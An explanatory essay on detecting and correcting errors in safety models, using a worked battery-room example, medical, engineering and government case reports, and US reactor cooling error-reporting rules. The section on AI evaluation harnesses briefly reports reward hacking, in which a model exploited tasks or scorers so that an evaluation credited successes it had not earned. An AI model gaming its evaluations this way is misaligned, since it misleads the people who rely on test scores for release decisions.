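# Finding and correcting errors in safety models, and redoing the results that relied on them

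## What counts as a model error, and what has to be redone

A safety model is a calculation or computer program whose output people use to decide whether something is safe enough. Engineers use such models to predict how hot a reactor core would get in an accident, doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, and AI developers check a new model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities before releasing it. Safety models contain mistakes, and some are found only after the results are in use. Repairing the model is then less work than finding out which results came from the faulty version, recalculating them, and checking whether the decisions based on them still hold.

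An invented example is small enough to check by hand. A company wants to charge large batteries in a closed room. Four racks of batteries each give off 1.5 kilowatts of heat while charging, 6 kilowatts in all. A fan blows 0.4 kilograms of outside air through the room every second, and it takes about 1 kilojoule to warm a kilogram of air by 1 °C. On its way through the room the air therefore warms by

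6 ÷ (0.4 × 1) = 15 °C.

If the outside air is 25 °C, the air leaves the room at 40 °C. The battery maker allows at most 45 °C, so the company approves charging with all four racks. The heat, the airflow and the outside temperature are the inputs. The division and the addition make up the formula, 40 °C is the output, 45 °C is the limit, and the approval is the decision. The 5 °C difference between the output and the limit is the margin.

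### Five kinds of error

Suppose the model contains wrong data because the airflow figure came from the data sheet of a larger fan than the one on the wall. The installed fan moves only 0.25 kilograms of air a second, so the air warms by 24 °C and leaves at 49 °C. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) addresses this with an "input pedigree", a record that traces each input from its source through storage and processing to the form the model uses. With this record, anyone can compare the model number on the data sheet with the one on the fan.

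The error can also be in the code. The program should add up the heat from four racks, but its loop stops one rack early, so it counts 4.5 kilowatts and prints 36.25 °C. The correct temperature, 40 °C, is still below the limit, so the approval still stands, but the margin is smaller than the company believed.

The formula can be wrong even when the program implements it exactly. The battery maker's limit applies to the surface of the cells, while the formula gives the temperature of the air. A charging cell is hotter than the air around it. If the difference is 8 °C, the surface is at 48 °C when the air is at 40 °C.

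The analyst assumed, without measurements, that the outside air would never get warmer than 25 °C, but on a 35 °C afternoon the air leaves the room at 50 °C. A checker can't look up an assumption in a data sheet, so the UK Government Analysis Function, in its guidance on checking analysis, *The AQuA Book* (2025), asks analysts to log each assumption, its effect, its reliability, who made it and who signed it off.

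The last kind of error is using a model, even one with no mistakes in it, outside the conditions for which it has been tested. Suppose tests have confirmed the calculation for airflows between 0.2 and 0.6 kilograms a second, at which the air mixes well. A year later another team uses it for a small room with one rack and a fan that moves 0.1 kilograms a second. The answer is again 40 °C, but hot air collects under the ceiling at such a low flow, so this average is a poor guide to the temperature of the cells at the top of the rack. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of inputs in which a model's results compare well with reality or with another accepted reference. A program often still produces answers outside that region. NASA allows people to use them only with a warning that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and how this probably affects the result. The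 Government Analysis Function sees a greater risk of such misuse when several groups share a model for different purposes.

The program prints 40 °C in four of these five cases and 36.25 °C in the other. Both are believable temperatures for a room full of batteries. All five are therefore silent errors, meaning they raise no warning and produce a number in the expected range.

### Verification and validation

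Engineers verify a model by checking whether the calculation does what its specification requires, and validate it by checking whether it matches the world well enough for its intended use.

Definitions of verification agree fairly well. The US National Academies, in *Verification*, split it further into code verification (does the program correctly implement the intended method?) and solution verification (how accurately does that method solve the equations?). Solution verification hardly matters for a single division, but it does for a simulation that follows the air through the room in small steps, because even correct code will give a poor answer if the steps are too coarse.

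Definitions of validation differ in emphasis, and the difference has practical consequences. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, writing about computational simulation, define validation as comparison with experimental data. The Government Analysis Function defines it as checking that the analysis is fit for its users' purpose. The battery formula could meet the first definition but not the second, because a thermometer in the outgoing air would confirm 40 °C exactly, yet that would still be the wrong figure for a decision about cell surfaces. NASA combines the two ideas by asking for accuracy about the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

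So a result can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the company repairs the loop that skipped a rack. A checker calculates 40 °C from the specification and the program prints 40 °C, so the result passes verification. But a thermometer taped to a cell then reads 48 °C, so the result fails validation.

A faulty program can also match reality by luck, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the loop still skips a rack, but one rack is off for maintenance on the day of the test. The predicted and measured air temperatures are both 36.25 °C, but only because the test took place under the one condition in which the fault makes no difference. NASA puts verification before validation to reduce risk, and this order helps prevent such accidental matches.

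Wrong data doesn't fit neatly under either question. If the specification lists an airflow of 0.4, the program satisfies it, and if the validation test takes place in a trial room with the larger fan, the measurements agree too. To find the error, somebody has to trace the number back to the actual fan.

### The correction sequence

If the company discovers six months after the approval that the fan figure was wrong, eight steps should follow in sequence. Quality rules for nuclear plants, laboratories and spacecraft each contain some of them.

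1. Detect the error. A technician servicing the fan notices that its model number does not match the data sheet. NASA recommends that users have a way to report unusual results to a model's developers, and requires a record of every defect from discovery to closure.

2. Make the situation safe. The company switches off two racks, which brings the air down to 37 °C even with the weaker fan. NQA-1, an American quality standard for nuclear facilities whose editions EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, has set side by side, requires control over any further use until someone has properly dealt with the defect. This step cannot wait for a full analysis, because the batteries go on charging in the meantime.

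3. Estimate the effect. A quick sum gives 49 °C for four racks, 4 °C over the limit. The size of the effect determines how urgent everything else is. PJLA (2021), an accreditation body for laboratories, suggests grading faulty work from acceptable to intolerable, with the worst grade for errors that directly harm the results customers have received; US rules for reactor cooling models set a threshold in degrees.

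4. Trace what depends on the error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told power companies in *Information Notice No. 86-77* (1986) that they were responsible for evaluating how errors in computer codes affected "past and present safety-related design calculations". The word "past" makes this a large task. EFCOG's *Software Assessment Checklist* extends the question to retired software. In the example, the company finds that a calculation for a second room copied the 0.4, and that its insurer has a report quoting 40 °C. It also needs an extent-of-condition review, a search for other places where the same kind of error may have occurred: perhaps other data sheets do not match the equipment either.

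5. Recalculate the affected results with the full method, since the quick sum of step 3 served only to judge urgency.

6. Recheck the decisions. The approval for four racks falls. The second room has three racks and the same weak fan, so its temperature goes from about 36 °C to 43 °C. Its approval stands, with a margin of 2 °C where the company had believed in almost 9, and somebody now has to judge whether 2 °C is enough.

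7. Notify the people who relied on the old figures, here the insurer and the staff of both rooms. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory must analyse the impact on previous results, decide whether the faulty work is acceptable and, as PJLA sets out, notify the customer and recall the work where necessary. If anyone is in danger, the first warning belongs in step 2.

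8. Test the repair. Somebody may have corrected the airflow in one file while another part of the program keeps its own copy of the old number. NASA uses the term "regression testing" for selective checks that a change has had no unintended effects. Some of this testing has to come before step 5, or the new results may be wrong as well. What remains for the end is to confirm that the corrected version has replaced the faulty one everywhere.

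Completing every step matters more than the order. A company that stops after step 5 has a correct model, but its approval for four racks is still on file, and somebody may rely on it to switch the other two racks back on.

### Three ways of redoing a result

"Calculating it again" can mean three things, and each catches different errors. Suppose the company replaces its one-line sum with a program that calculates the room temperature for each of the 8,760 hours in a year, stores all the values, and picks the highest.

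Recomputation starts from the stored values and repeats only the later steps. It will reveal that the last step reported the average instead of the maximum, or confused two units. An error in the fan figure would go undetected, because that figure already affected all 8,760 values. Recomputation takes little computing power and remains possible when the original system is gone or too expensive to run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) used this method on two public rankings of AI agents and found errors that had raised no warning.

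A rerun executes the same program again and produces new outputs. If the program involves no chance, the same inputs give the same answer, including any error, so two matching runs are no evidence that either is right. If the runs differ, someone may have altered a file, the published number may have come from another version, or an analyst may have done a step by hand without recording it. When chance does play a part, as it usually does when an AI model attempts a task, repeated runs show how widely the results vary. For randomised methods, the Government Analysis Function looks for results in line with expectation rather than exact matches. But if a single new run differs from the old result, the cause could be either an error or chance.

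In reimplementation, a second programmer writes the calculation again from the specification, without seeing the original code. If the old program prints 36.25 °C and the new one prints 40 °C, then one of them has a bug, or the two programmers have read an unclear specification differently. This is the strongest of the three methods against wrong code, but it doesn't catch common-mode errors, which are errors that supposedly independent versions share. For example, both programmers will calculate the temperature of the air if the specification tells them to, and both will use the larger fan's airflow if they work from the same data sheet. The methods can also be combined, and Liu repeated part of the recomputation with independently written code.

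None of the three would show that summer afternoons reach 35 °C, that the cells are hotter than the air, or that heat collects under the ceiling of the small room. Someone has to take measurements on site to find those errors.

### The evaluation harness and the safety case

In AI model testing, the evaluation harness corresponds to the battery-room program. It is the code that gives an AI model tasks and tools, runs it, logs it and scores it. (OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines the harness somewhat more narrowly, centring on the prompts, tools and memory through which the model works, and lists scoring separately.) The inputs are the tasks, the model, its tools and its budget, which evaluators often count in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The run and the scoring rule together correspond to the formula. The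 output is a score, such as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. The limit is the level of ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold the model back, and the decision is whether to release it. The limit and the decision lie outside the harness, usually in a company's safety policy.

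All five kinds of error have equivalents here. A task with a missing file or an incorrect answer key is wrong data, and a bug in the grading program is wrong code. A scoring rule that gives credit for shortcuts resembles the wrong formula. OpenAI cites the example of GPT-5.4, for which METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits the task or its scorer instead of doing the intended work, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Most evaluations also assume that the model is trying to do well. Finally, the budget sets the range in which a score is valid. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by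 up to 59% and was still rising. A score from the smaller budget may be correct for that budget, but it doesn't show how much an attacker with more money could get out of the model. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is the hazardous mistake, just as a temperature that was too low was for the batteries.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the battery room, it might argue that charging is safe because the cells stay below 45 °C and a smoke detector cuts the power if one overheats anyway. The temperature calculation and the detector tests are the evidence, which is the input. The reasoning from evidence to conclusion corresponds to the formula, and the conclusion is the output. The limit is the level of risk that a regulator or a company will accept, and the decision is permission to operate.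 The 40 °C that the temperature calculation gave as its output is an input here, so an error in it has to be traced into every safety case that quotes the number. A safety case for an AI model depends on test scores in the same way. Its numbers can be recomputed, but the argument connecting them is mostly prose and can't be rerun like a program, so a reader has to find any flaws in it. In the battery room, for example, a reader would have to check whether the smoke detector and the fan share a power supply, because one power failure could then disable both.

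## Case reports from medicine, engineering and government

In the invented battery room example, the error lasted six months, and everything that depended on it was in one building or the insurer's files. Real errors have lasted longer and spread further. A heart-risk calculator in British doctors' software gave some patients wrong scores for seven years, and a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent gave cancer patients too little radiation for nine years. A concrete gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord because an error had left its walls too weak, and another error forced the British government to cancel a competition for a railway contract.

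### The QRISK2 heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Family doctors in the UK (GPs) used it to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In 2014 the risk threshold in the official guidance fell from 20% to 10%, and GPs were to offer statins to people above it if lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. Even a small error in the formula could therefore change a patient's treatment, for example by raising a score from 9% to 11%.

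About 2,600 practices ran ClinRisk's QRISK2 calculator inside SystmOne, TPP's patient-record program. QRISK2 used a set of diagnosis codes called Read 2, while SystmOne used one called CTV3. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that mistakes in matching the two sets made the problem worse. If the code for diabetes, for example, has no correct match in the other set, the formula treats the patient as not having diabetes and returns too low a risk. Other mismatches can raise the score. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), said patients may have received scores that were too high or too low.

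The formula was sound, so scores were right when doctors entered the data by hand. SystmOne used the faulty matching when it filled in the calculator's fields from a patient's record or calculated scores for many patients at once in a search. Anyone who cleared the fields and typed in the data, or used the calculator on its own website, bypassed the matching. NHS England explained this in a letter to practices, which the GP magazine Pulse reprinted as *In full*. The same patient could get two different scores from the same formula, and scoring a few dozen patients both ways might have exposed the fault years earlier. AI evaluators can make a similar comparison by giving a model some tasks by hand and checking whether the harness produces the same scores.

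The wrong scores went back to 2009. NHS England credits TPP with identifying the mapping errors in April 2016, though its letter does not describe how the company found them. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. Practices learned the size of the problem on 29 April, but the calculator stayed on until the MHRA directed TPP to disable it in May. Doctors could therefore keep calculating doubtful scores for weeks before anyone took the second step of the correction sequence, making the situation safe. The regulator also began to investigate whether other tools in SystmOne had the same fault.

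The first lists of patients covered only scores since October 2015 and had about 20 names for each partner in a practice, according to Pulse. Later lists went back towards 2009. TPP drew up new mappings with the MHRA and a national health-data body, and told Pulse that outsiders had validated the corrected tool. TPP then recalculated each patient's score from the latest data in the record and compared it with the score on file. NHS England's clinical directors set the order in which practices should review patients whose treatment might have to change.

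| Priority | Treatment now | Score on file | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or a condition that calls for statins anyway |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | Between 10% and 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

This selects patients by the decision at stake, regardless of the size of the error. Someone not on a statin whose score goes from 9% to 11% is on the list, but someone whose score goes from 11% to 19% is not. The figure of 260,000 to 270,000 affected patients is therefore probably the number on the review lists, since TPP described it as about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices. It would leave out patients whose wrong score was on the same side of every threshold as the correct one. It may also include some whose original score was correct but who have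 since grown older, because the new calculation used their present age. The number of scores that the mapping errors changed could be larger or smaller than 270,000.

For the third group, patients already on statins, a new score could not show whether the old one had been wrong. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score. If a patient on statins has 12% on file and 8% today, the old score may have been too high, or the drug may be working. NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and that they could stay on the drug, or stop and have the score repeated every year. A new score also could not help anyone who had already had a stroke after a wrongly low result, or side effects from a statin prescribed on a wrongly high one. Grant Ingrams, deputy chair of the GPs' committee on computing, pointed out both kinds of harm. The MHRA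 rated the overall risk as low, and NHS England found the average difference between old and new scores relatively small, but an average is little guide to the effect on patients close to a threshold.

About half of the practices had not opened their lists of affected patients when NHS England raised the matter with GP representatives, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. Practices were then paid £6.50 for each affected patient whose record they reviewed, under a programme funded by TPP and set out in NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017). Claims for all 260,000 patients would have come to about £1.7 million. Practices had until 31 May 2017 to claim for the reviews and until 31 October to start any treatment that patients needed. TPP had corrected the calculator in June 2016, about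 two months after identifying the fault, so the treatment deadline fell sixteen months after the correction.

### Radiotherapy at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary

The calculation at this hospital in Stoke-on-Trent determined how long a radiotherapy machine should irradiate each patient. The time depended on distance, because the beam weakens with the square of the distance from its source. For many treatments, staff placed the patient's skin at a standard distance of 100 centimetres. In a second technique, isocentric treatment, they placed the tumour at 100 centimetres so that the machine could turn around it. This brought the skin closer to the source, so the same exposure time delivered more radiation and staff had to shorten it by a correction factor.

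In 1982 the hospital began to use a planning computer that already made this correction. Staff continued to make it by hand as well. A simplified sum gives the size of the effect. If the tumour lies 10 centimetres below the skin, the skin is 90 centimetres from the source and the factor is

(90 ÷ 100)² = 0.81.

Applying the correction twice instead of once gives the patient 19% less than the right dose. The shortfall is about 6% for a tumour 3 centimetres deep and about 34% for one at 19 centimetres. This is consistent with press reports at the time. The Roanoke Times' *Computer Error Blamed for Cancer Deaths* (1993) reported doses up to 35% below those prescribed, and counted 1,045 patients between 1982 and 1991. Other reports rounded the number to "nearly" or "more than" 1,000.

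Newspapers differed more about the cause. The American report blamed errors in a computer program, while The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder* described a machine that someone had set up wrongly. An independent inquiry singled out the hospital's principal radiotherapy physicist for an "error of professional judgement", as The Independent reported when she was about to return to her job. Yet the computer's adjustment was correct, and the manual adjustment had been correct before the computer was introduced. Someone checking either adjustment alone would have found nothing wrong, because the error came from combining them, as it did with QRISK2 and SystmOne.

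The error went undetected for nine years, partly because too little radiation produces no alarming sign, whereas an overdose can cause burns. A tumour may grow back after an underdose, but tumours sometimes grow back after a full dose too, so each recurrence looked like an ordinary failure of treatment. The hospital discovered the mistake in December 1991, after it had installed a new planning system whose results disagreed with those of the old one. The new system had unintentionally served as a reimplementation. AI evaluators could get the same benefit deliberately whenever they replace a harness, by running the old and new ones on the same model before they retire the old one.

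Two cancer specialists, Daniel Ash and Thelma Bates, then studied the outcomes of the 1,045 patients. In 492 of them the cancer had come back at the treated site in a way that the low dose might explain. That figure is an upper limit on the harm to this group, since some of these cancers would have returned after a full dose. The 1993 inquiry concluded that the error might have contributed to dozens of deaths, while Ceefax's *Call for radiotherapy review in UK* (1994), a page of the BBC's teletext news, noted that nobody had ever established whether anyone died of it. Both statements can be true, because doctors can estimate how many recurrences the underdose caused by comparing the group's recurrence rate with the expected rate, without being able to identify any patient whose cancer returned because of it.

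The hospital could calculate the missing radiation but could not give it to the patients years later, because radiotherapy depends on delivering the planned dose within weeks. The remaining remedy was compensation, and after five years of dispute, lawyers for 95 victims and their relatives agreed a settlement of £2 million. Ceefax also reported that an independent review body wanted radiotherapy departments throughout Britain to review their working practices, in effect a national extent-of-condition review.

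### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform planned for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and made of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. There were small triangular spaces, called tricells, where the cells met. These were open at the top and filled with water when the builders lowered the base into the sea, so their walls had to withstand water pressure on one side with only air on the other. Engineers used the calculation to set the thickness of these walls and the amount of steel in them. They could not just add concrete to be safe, because a base that was too heavy would not float properly.

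The Sleipner platform's designers used finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into many small blocks, called elements, calculates the forces at points on each block and fills in the values between them. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported what Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company that owned the platform, found out about this analysis. It had 23,000 elements, and in the area of the failure its shear forces, which push one part of a wall sideways past the part next to it, were only 53% of the correct values, an underestimate of 47%. Other accounts put the underestimate at 43% or 45%.

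Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, traced the inaccuracy to how the designers, Norwegian Contractors, had divided the tricells into elements for the computer model. They had made the walls thinner to save weight, then found them too long for their thickness, so they filled the sharp corners with a little concrete. This shortened the walls but also reduced the number of elements across each wall from six to four. Some elements were skewed, with angles up to 26 degrees off a right angle.

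A hand calculation would have given the shear force exactly. The water presses evenly along the wall, and by symmetry each end carries half of the load:

shear force at each end = pressure × length of wall ÷ 2.

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, works through this calculation for a simplified tricell with a wall 5 metres long. Under 65 metres of water, each end of the wall carries about 1.6 million newtons for every metre of height. A computer result equal to 53% of that force would be about 0.85 million newtons. NAFEMS also shows that the result depends on how forces are read from a finite-element program. Even on its finest grid, one common method gave shear forces that differed by about 20% depending on which side of the critical section it used.

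The designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains how this made the first error harder to see. The software checked thousands of places under hundreds of loads and listed the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. At the ends of the tricell walls, the estimated load was too low and the estimated strength too high, so the software left these places off the list. The same can happen when AI evaluators read only the transcripts that a program has flagged, because they never see the problems the program misses.

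The third fault was in the arrangement of the steel. The bars across the corner of the tricell were too short, and the stirrups, smaller bars that hold a wall together against shear, stopped just below the place that broke. Collins and colleagues calculated that with either longer corner bars or stirrups that continued further up, the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water. Statoil concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

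The main calculation dates from the autumn of 1988 and the following winter, and the error remained until 23 August 1991. Reviewers came close to finding it. According to Wackers, the outside checking firm, Veritec, worried about long, narrow elements, and in response two consultants on the design team examined every skewed element. They had some in the domes changed but left those in the tricells. A handbook for the program allowed skews of up to 45 degrees, and the designers of an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, had used similar elements in its domes without trouble. Veritec saw only the documents that Statoil selected, and Statoil had cut its own review hours to save money.

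A tricell wall cracked while the crew was lowering the base to receive its deck. Water poured into a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it, and the structure sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped. Statoil's investigators considered 24 other possible causes before concluding that the tricell had failed. They and their technical adviser, the research institute SINTEF, attributed the failure to a serious error in the finite-element analysis together with badly anchored steel. SINTEF's engineers had recalculated the forces with other software, and full-scale tests of wall sections confirmed the results.

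Collins and Vecchio, at the University of Toronto, analysed the wall again with their own model of how reinforced concrete cracks. Their first run predicted failure under 62 metres of water, within 5% of the estimated 65 metres at which the wall failed in the fjord. The same wall should have held until 120 metres according to the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which the designers had used. The Toronto result is good evidence for the explanation of this accident, but because Collins and Vecchio knew the failure depth when they ran the model, it is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict another accident.

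Wackers accepts the technical findings but disputes that anyone made an error. He argues that the designers broke no rule, and that each choice was reasonable by the standards of their trade and became an error only through the later investigation. He explains persuasively that the reviewers did not object because they compared the model with handbooks and earlier platforms, and it passed. But the shear force was wrong by almost half, regardless of what the handbooks allowed, and a calculation done without the computer model would have revealed this. Collins and colleagues noted that expensive and very formal quality procedures had missed the errors, and recommended hand calculations for every structure, however complex.

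Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), from a Norwegian industrial-heritage site, reports that on the day of the sinking Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the base of its Draugen platform, already under construction, probably had the same weakness. Shell stopped work and commissioned in-house and outside analyses. After about three months, the analyses agreed with the results of the contractor's model tests, and construction resumed. Shell's manager for the base recalled that from then on he had independent experts test every important conclusion.

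The first base was rubble on the floor of the fjord, and the total loss came to about $700 million. Statoil could not wait for a corrected computer analysis before starting on a replacement, because the lost gas was worth perhaps $1 million a day. The engineers designed the new base by hand, using methods from twenty years earlier, and had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived. The new base received its deck in April 1993. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) called for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and for more robust ways of calculating the forces in a section.

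### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin, the existing operator, to run the trains between London, north-west England and Scotland. Both had promised payments to the government over more than thirteen years. A company that promises too much may abandon the contract when fewer people travel, so the department required each bidder's owners to pledge a loan for years when income was low, with larger loans for riskier bids. The department set the size of the loan partly by using a model, developed for another purpose, of how the railway's income depends on economic growth.

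The officials who used the model made mistakes about inflation and passenger numbers. The model's results were in constant prices, which exclude inflation, but the loan had to cover losses at future prices. With inflation at 3% a year, prices rise by 47% in thirteen years, so a loan that ignores inflation is much too small by the end of the contract. Officials then departed from the model's results when they set the two loans, and treated the bidders inconsistently.

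This error lasted only weeks after the announcement, because a competitor, Virgin, had a reason to challenge the decision. Virgin went to court, and officials found the mistakes while preparing the department's defence. On 3 October the government cancelled the competition. Correcting the loans would not have been enough, because the bidders had never received the model. They could not have known what a given bid would cost them in guarantees, and they might have made different bids with the right figures. The government refunded the bidders' costs of tens of millions of pounds, kept Virgin running the trains for the time being and paused its other franchise competitions.

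Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the department's own board, led the inquiry into what had gone wrong. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed models across the government to find out how many others could cause such damage. In his final report, in March 2013, he counted more than 500 business-critical models, those on which serious financial, legal or policy consequences depended. He recommended that each have a named senior owner and that departments publish lists of them.

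The Aqua Book, first published in 2015, came out of this review. The Government Analysis Function's latest edition, from 2025, distinguishes the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who carries it out, the assurer who checks it and the approver who signs it off. It says checking should be proportionate to the harm an error could do. If the department had worked this way in 2012, someone other than the analyst would have had to ask whether a model built for one purpose suited another, and which year's prices its results were in. The book is guidance, however, and a department can fill all four roles and still miss an error, as happened with the checks on Sleipner A.

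### What case reports leave out

People learned of these four errors because something outside the calculation exposed them, or at least because a supplier eventually checked. The hospital might have continued to underdose patients without the new planning system, and FirstGroup might have run the trains on the basis of a miscalculated loan if Virgin had not sued. Errors that nobody finds don't lead to inquiries, which supply most of the detail in case reports.

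The calculation error at Sleipner A would have gone undetected if the wall had been slightly stronger. The wall broke under about 65 metres of water. It needed to hold 70 metres for the deck to be fitted, and should have held 105 with the required safety factor of 1.5. A wall that broke at 75 metres would have survived the fitting, and at sea the base would have stood about 20 metres higher in the water. The calculation would have been almost as wrong, but the platform would have produced gas with far less margin than its owners believed, and Draugen would have kept the same fault.

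For this reason, one can't calculate an error rate from such cases. Sleipner A was the twelfth base of its type from Norwegian Contractors and the only one to sink, but at least one other base had the same error, so one in twelve is only the rate of sinkings. Macpherson's count covers more than 500 important models but doesn't include how many were wrong. The cases also overrepresent reviews that missed an error, because a review that catches one before anybody uses the result seldom leaves a public record. Sleipner A doesn't show that formal quality checks are useless, since nobody has listed the weak walls that such checks prevented. To estimate how often models are wrong, one needs a group of models whose owners must report every error above a certain size. Estimating how often reviewers notice errors requires putting known errors into a model and counting how many the reviewers find.

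## Error reports for reactor cooling models

Owners of American nuclear power plants use models to predict how hot the fuel would get if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. They must report every error they find that affects the predicted temperature to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and many of these reports are public. The reports include small, harmless errors that never lead to an inquiry, with an estimate of how many degrees each one changed the prediction.

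### What a cooling model calculates

Reactor fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin metal tubes, called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so emergency pumps must force new water into the reactor before the tubes get too hot. A cooling model calculates how the pressure, water and heat change during such an accident, in small time steps, and engineers run it for breaks of many sizes and in many places. Its main output is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature reached anywhere on the tubes, which may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

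The limit mainly protects the tubes from becoming brittle. Hot cladding reacts with steam, and oxygen moves into the metal. When the emergency water arrives, it cools the tubes suddenly, and brittle tubes may break and let the fuel collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through. Clifford (2012) explains in *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report* that the temperature limit works together with a second limit, which allows the reaction to consume at most 17% of the cladding's thickness. The reaction also gives off heat. Lochbaum (2016) says in *Nuclear Safety Temperature Calculations* that this heat starts to matter at about 1,800 °F and becomes much greater above 2,200 °F.

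Later experiments have cast some doubt on the limits themselves. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal operation, and hydrogen speeds up the damage from oxygen. Clifford reports that old cladding can therefore become brittle below 2,200 °F and with less than 17% oxidation. So a plant could calculate correctly and still compare the result with a limit that is too generous.

### The reporting rule

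The duty to report is in paragraph (a)(3) of a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.46. Its current text is in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The duty covers any change to or error in an accepted cooling model, or in the way somebody applied it. The rule's definition of a model takes in the computer programs, the assumptions, the input values and the procedures for handling input and output, so a wrong number in an input file counts just as much as a bug in the code. A plant owner who finds an error has to take these steps:

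1. Estimate the effect on the peak cladding temperature in the worst accident that the model has calculated. A full recalculation can come later.
2. Test whether the error is significant. It is if it changes the temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), or if the sizes of the accumulated changes and errors, added up without their plus and minus signs, come to more than 50 °F.
3. Report every change or error that affects the temperature calculation at least once a year, with its nature and estimated effect.
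4. Report a significant error within 30 days, and include a proposed schedule for a new analysis or for other action to show that the plant meets the rule. Unless the plant has an approved scheduling system of its own, NRC staff set the schedule within 60 days of receiving the proposal.
5. If the corrected result breaks the temperature limit or one of the rule's other limits, report this as an event under separate rules, and propose immediate steps to show compliance or to bring the plant into compliance.

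A company with an approved standard reactor design must also send its error reports to every plant owner or applicant that refers to the design. They therefore hear of an error directly from the company, and nobody has to trace them afterwards, as in the battery room.

The NRC last amended this rule in August 2007, and that text was still in force on 17 July 2026. Larger changes may follow. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria. It would also let them change some calculation methods without NRC review if they ran an acceptable programme of verification and validation. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In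 September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described a proposed overhaul that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. Neither proposal was in force by early October. That month, the NRC completed a narrower rule on reusing data from government demonstration reactors and called it "the first major change" to its reactor regulations under a 2025 presidential order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

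### Why errors may not cancel

Suppose a model gives a peak temperature of 2,000 °F. Engineers find two errors in it. The model overstates how well steam cools the tubes, and correcting this adds 40 °F. It also uses too high a temperature for the emergency water, and correcting that subtracts 30 °F.

Net change: 40 − 30 = 10 °F

Sum of the sizes: 40 + 30 = 70 °F

The corrected temperature is 2,010 °F, still far below the limit, and neither error is significant alone. But the sizes of the two errors add up to 70 °F, which is more than the 50 °F threshold, so the owner must report them within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis.

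The rule gives no reason for ignoring the signs, but there are good ones. Two errors that offset each other in one accident may not do so in another. If the pipe breaks in a different place, the effect of the water temperature may disappear while the steam error stays at 40 °F. The sum of the sizes measures how far the model has moved from the one the NRC accepted, while the net change measures only how far the answer has moved. Letting changes cancel would also tempt an owner who had found an error of +60 °F to put off the report by looking for a refinement worth −20 °F.

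The two sums can differ widely, as they did at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. Myers (2001), in *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models*, notified the NRC of an error in how the model treated heat radiating from the cladding. The error changed the calculated temperature by only 6 °F, but it required a 30-day report because the accumulated total had already passed 50 °F. For a large break at Unit 1, the listed effects gave a net increase of 80 °F, but the sum of their absolute values was 388 °F. The resulting temperature was 2,167 °F, which was 33 °F below the limit. One entry, for a gap at a pipe nozzle, lowered the temperature by 111 °F. Without it the total would have been 2,278 °F, so the plant's compliance depended on that estimate being roughly right.

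Some of the faults at Beaver Valley resemble those in other fields. One program integrated an equation for cladding stretch twice in every time step, much as the hospital in Stoke-on-Trent applied its distance correction twice. Another applied a tube-swelling formula outside the range of the data it was based on.

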